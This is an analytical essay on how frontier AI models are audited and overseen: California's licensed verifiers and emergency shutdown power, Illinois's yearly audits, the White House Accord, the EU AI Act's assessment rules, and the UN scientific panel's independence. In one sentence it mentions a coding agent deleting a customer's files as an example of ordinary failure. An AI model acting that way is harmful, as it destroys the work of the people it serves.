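California's proposals would move most of the important choices from companies to the state. The state would set minimum standards, and companies would need independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, have enough access to carry them out and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). A company could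 still ask to keep a trade secret from the public, but it could no longer decide what the government learns about the verifier's findings.

The agency also suggests that the state consider having officials assign verifiers to companies. This would address the soft pressure that Saurous described, and more directly than a rule about fees would, because a verifier with a legal right to enter would not have to worry about being invited back. In Gujarat, random assignment was one part of a package that made pollution audits far more accurate. But the method of assignment matters, because officials who choose a verifier for a particular case could favour a friendly one, as some agencies do when they pick peer reviewers.

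Companies would still pay the verifiers. The state would add a surcharge to those fees and spend the money on CalCompute, a planned public computing service. If companies could choose their verifier, the surcharge would give them another reason to look for a cheap one. But verifiers with access to CalCompute might not have to ask the company under investigation for free credits.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool the money for evaluations instead, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Evaluators would then not depend on any single company for their income. But companies would still provide part of the money, and whoever manages the pool would decide which evaluators get work.

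The most forceful proposal would give state officials an emergency power to order a company to shut down a model. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the company could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The emergency office would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

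These safeguards apply when the state stops a model, but the state could also wrongly leave a dangerous model running. No company would go to court over that mistake, and there would be no shutdown order to trigger an investigation. Officials worried about their reputation might therefore lean towards inaction, like Leaver's weaker regulators. The pressure might reverse after a public disaster, when failing to act would look worse. The legislature could reduce the imbalance by having someone review a sample of the serious warnings that officials did not act on.

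Matt O'Shaughnessy, of the digital rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, thinks organisations that need an assessment only to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary assessments that companies commission to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent such empty exercises. They may be thinking of different companies. A law adds little at a company that already invites criticism, and could even make it less open, but it may be the only way to get outside scrutiny of a company that would otherwise refuse it.

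### Illinois and the White House Accord

In July 2026, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires major developers of advanced AI to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The audits start in 2028, and from then on a developer that expects a bad result won't be able to withdraw quietly, as companies could in METR's four-company pilot.

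Yearly audits are better suited to checking a company's practices than its individual models. By the time METR finished its reviews of Anthropic's February report, for instance, the company already had a stronger model. If a company releases several models a year, a yearly auditor will often review a model only after customers have been using it for months.

The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document known as the White House Accord. NPR reports that they promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would write testing requirements into federal law.

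Companies that signed the Accord can choose an auditor, limit its access and release a model whatever the auditor finds. The promise still has some value, because outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor and criticise it if it hasn't. They will find it much harder to see whether the auditor asked difficult questions, so a company that cares about its reputation has more reason to hire an auditor than to choose a demanding one.

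### Who may assess themselves in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its duties for "high-risk" systems do not apply yet, but when they do, Article 43 will let most providers assess their own compliance. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, marking exams or scoring people's credit will check its own quality controls and technical documents against the act. It will then declare that the product complies and put it on the market.

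Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance, have a stricter rule. The provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied official technical standards that cover the act's requirements. Otherwise it needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. AI in products such as medical devices and lifts follows the existing safety rules for those products, which often require an outside assessment too.

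Requiring outside assessors where standards are missing makes some sense, because it is harder for a provider to choose its own pass mark when it must meet a precise standard than when it has to interpret a general phrase such as "an appropriate level of accuracy". But an official standard may also leave a lot to the judgment of a provider that assesses itself. A provider can also conclude that its product isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It has to document that conclusion but doesn't need anyone's agreement before selling the product. National authorities can investigate later and have the product withdrawn.

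A notified body has far more power than a Californian auditor. It can examine the data used to train the system and, if other methods are not enough, the trained model itself. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. It can also refuse a certificate, without which the provider can't legally sell the system. Outsiders will be able to look up many certificates in a public database, but not the full assessments behind them.

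The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, so providers could shop for lenient verdicts, as happened with credit-rating agencies. The act makes this harder by requiring providers to declare that they haven't made the same application to another notified body, and by requiring notified bodies to tell one another about refusals. Notified bodies also can't help design the kind of systems they assess or sell consultancy that would compromise their judgment. At the national authority that authorises notified bodies, the officials who evaluate a candidate body may not also decide whether to authorise it.

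The act departs from this separation for biometric systems intended for police, immigration authorities or EU institutions. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the public authority that supervises such systems on the market does it instead of a notified body. This keeps sensitive police technology away from private assessors and prevents the provider from choosing its assessor. But if someone later complains about the system, the authority must investigate a product it certified.

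### The AI Office and general-purpose models

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but the act itself does not require an outside evaluator.

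That requirement comes from a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which companies can use to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is at least as safe as a similar model that has already been through the process. They may also go ahead without an evaluator if they searched early and could not find a qualified one, though they should then allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

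The company first decides for itself whether either exception applies. As with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, a company that underestimates a new model might also conclude that it doesn't need an outside evaluation. The code makes this easier to catch than an internal rule would, because the company must report its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. But the AI Office doesn't approve models before release. Meta refused to sign the code, and companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

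The AI Office organised the drafting of the code, helped judge whether it was adequate, receives the companies' reports and can evaluate their models. The Commission enforces the rules and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. It also wants more European businesses to build and use AI, and the AI Office works on that too. The old Atomic Energy Commission also combined promotion and regulation, but the European Commission has less reason to protect American developers than that agency had to protect its own reactor programme. It may have more reason to protect the code, since a disaster at a company that followed the code would reflect badly on those who wrote it.

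A scientific panel of up to 60 experts provides a partial check. Its members must be independent of AI developers and publish declarations of interests. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. However, the Commission selects the members and decides how to respond to an alert. It can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. If it appointed the people who had raised the alert, they would be checking their own suspicion, but it can appoint others instead.

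### The dispute over private verifiers

California's proposal for licensed verifiers draws on an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put forward in 2023. Elected governments would decide how much safety the public should get, and licensed private regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving it. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments can't hire enough specialists or rewrite their rules fast enough to keep up with AI, but private bodies can. Governments would keep control because they could take away a regulator's licence.

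Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, supports a related voluntary scheme in which AI developers certified by a licensed verifier would receive partial protection from lawsuits. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that this would "insulate the facts" from political decisions about what to require. The policy researcher Keller Scholl objects that good evidence doesn't protect facts from politics, since politicians still fight over vaccines even though they are safe.

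Scholl also doubts that the threat of losing a licence would discipline anyone. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of only $745,000. Clients did abandon Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. He also notes that a private regulator in Hadfield and Clark's scheme could impose meaningful penalties on a developer, while a verifier in Fathom's version could do little except drop the client and lose the income.

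A calculation with invented figures shows when the threat of losing a licence would deter a verifier from being lenient. Suppose the verifier earns an extra $2 million a year by being lenient and would lose $50 million if the state withdrew its licence. Leniency pays unless the chance of losing the licence in a given year is above 4%. If only a catastrophe could expose the verifier, and one happens about once a century, the chance is about 1%. If the state instead repeats a random tenth of the verifier's tests every year and reliably recognises a lenient result, the chance is at least 10%.

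Hadfield and Clark's plan therefore needs a way to find bad verdicts before a disaster happens. Repeating tests is easier for measurable questions, such as whether a model refuses to help with a known type of cyberattack, but less useful for the most serious risks. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative outside the specific settings of the tests. A second verifier might get the same result and be just as wrong about how the model will behave in use.

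Scholl also argues that customers won't demand strict verification. People who buy a building want a strong fire code because they might be inside during a fire. A business that buys an AI service may prefer a lenient verifier, since the product will have more features and other people may suffer most of the harm. This argument seems right for catastrophes, in which most victims would not be customers, but it is less convincing for ordinary failures that harm the customer directly, such as a coding agent deleting the customer's files.

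California's November proposals address some of these criticisms. Developers could not opt out, the state would write the basic standards and see the full findings, and officials might assign the verifiers. If they did, the state could keep some competition by giving more work to verifiers whose results hold up when others repeat them. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the proposals, so her support for them is not an independent endorsement of her own idea. A government agency could instead do all the testing itself. It would have no paying customers, but it would have to recruit scarce specialists on public salaries and would have its own past rulings to defend.

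### Who checks the public body

An agency that licenses verifiers has a reason to defend the ones it approved. If a verifier passes a dangerous model, people will ask why the agency licensed that verifier, and the agency may prefer to call the failure an isolated mistake. The European Commission can investigate doubts about a notified body's competence, so the national authority that approved the body isn't the only one that can review it. California's laws contain no equivalent power, although the state's courts and legislature can hold the agency to account.

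Sometimes the government itself makes the decision. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through an export-control directive, which the government reversed after 18 days. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that both steps rested on executive discretion rather than a process set out in law. Without an independent account of the evidence at each point, outsiders can't tell whether the government was too cautious in June, whether it changed its mind too quickly, or whether the danger passed in between.

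An international body of scientists could in principle provide such an account. The United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to summarise evidence for governments, and its 40 experts published a preliminary report in the summer of 2026. The panel does not approve models or rule on whether a particular model is safe. But governments may rely on its view of the risks when making those decisions, so it needs to be credible.

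Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued in July that the panel had not shown how it secures its independence. Member states appointed the experts from a shortlist by the UN Secretary-General. The panel named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its funders but did not disclose the amounts or any conditions, and it published no declarations of its members' interests. Its secretariat belongs to a UN office that has its own policies to promote. The researchers stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

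They also found that the panel's claims about what AI can do relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, even though the panel had warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The panel may have had little choice, because developers control access to the most advanced models. But it could still have explained how it allowed for the source of each figure, as the researchers ask.

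The panel presented a broad consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point". Readers can tell that some members disagreed, but not which conclusions they doubted. This may be the united front that Visser and Swank described, but a panel that had to produce a single text quickly might also leave out the details of its disagreements.

The researchers also think the panel paid too much attention to catastrophic risks and too little to harms from existing systems, and that it undervalued laws such as the AI Act. A more independent panel might have reached the same conclusions. The article discloses that Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. This gives her a stake in the panel's success, and perhaps makes her criticism more credible than her praise would have been.

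Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its method for settling disputes, its members' interests and the competing views where no consensus exists. They also want donors to pay into a common fund, the scientific work to be separated from the secretariat, and a standing committee to handle conflicts of interest. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the panel's head signed a September letter urging AI companies to use evaluators who disclose and reduce their conflicts, which suggests sympathy with the general principle. Outsiders would have to trust a conflicts committee too, so publishing the disagreements would help them more directly, because other scientists could then examine the disputed evidence.

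### The designs compared

The table covers the main American and European designs as of November 2026. "Stop" includes refusing permission before release and ordering a withdrawal afterwards.

| Design | Status | Who sets the standard | Who appoints and pays an outside checker | Who can stop the product | Who must receive the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed, not yet operating | Largely the company | The company, if it wants one | Nobody under these laws | The company |
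| California's November report | Proposed | The state | The state might appoint, and the company would pay | The state, in an emergency | The state, without redactions |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | The company | The company | The company | Nobody by law |
| EU rules for most high-risk systems | Law, duties not yet applied | EU law and technical standards | No outside checker required | National authorities, after release | The company keeps records for the authorities |
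| EU rules for biometric systems not fully covered by standards | Law, duties not yet applied | EU law | The company, except for police, immigration and EU bodies | The notified body before release, and national authorities afterwards | The company, with refusals also reported to other notified bodies |
| EU rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Law in force, code voluntary | EU law and the code | The company, if it signed the code and no exception applies | The Commission, after release | The AI Office |
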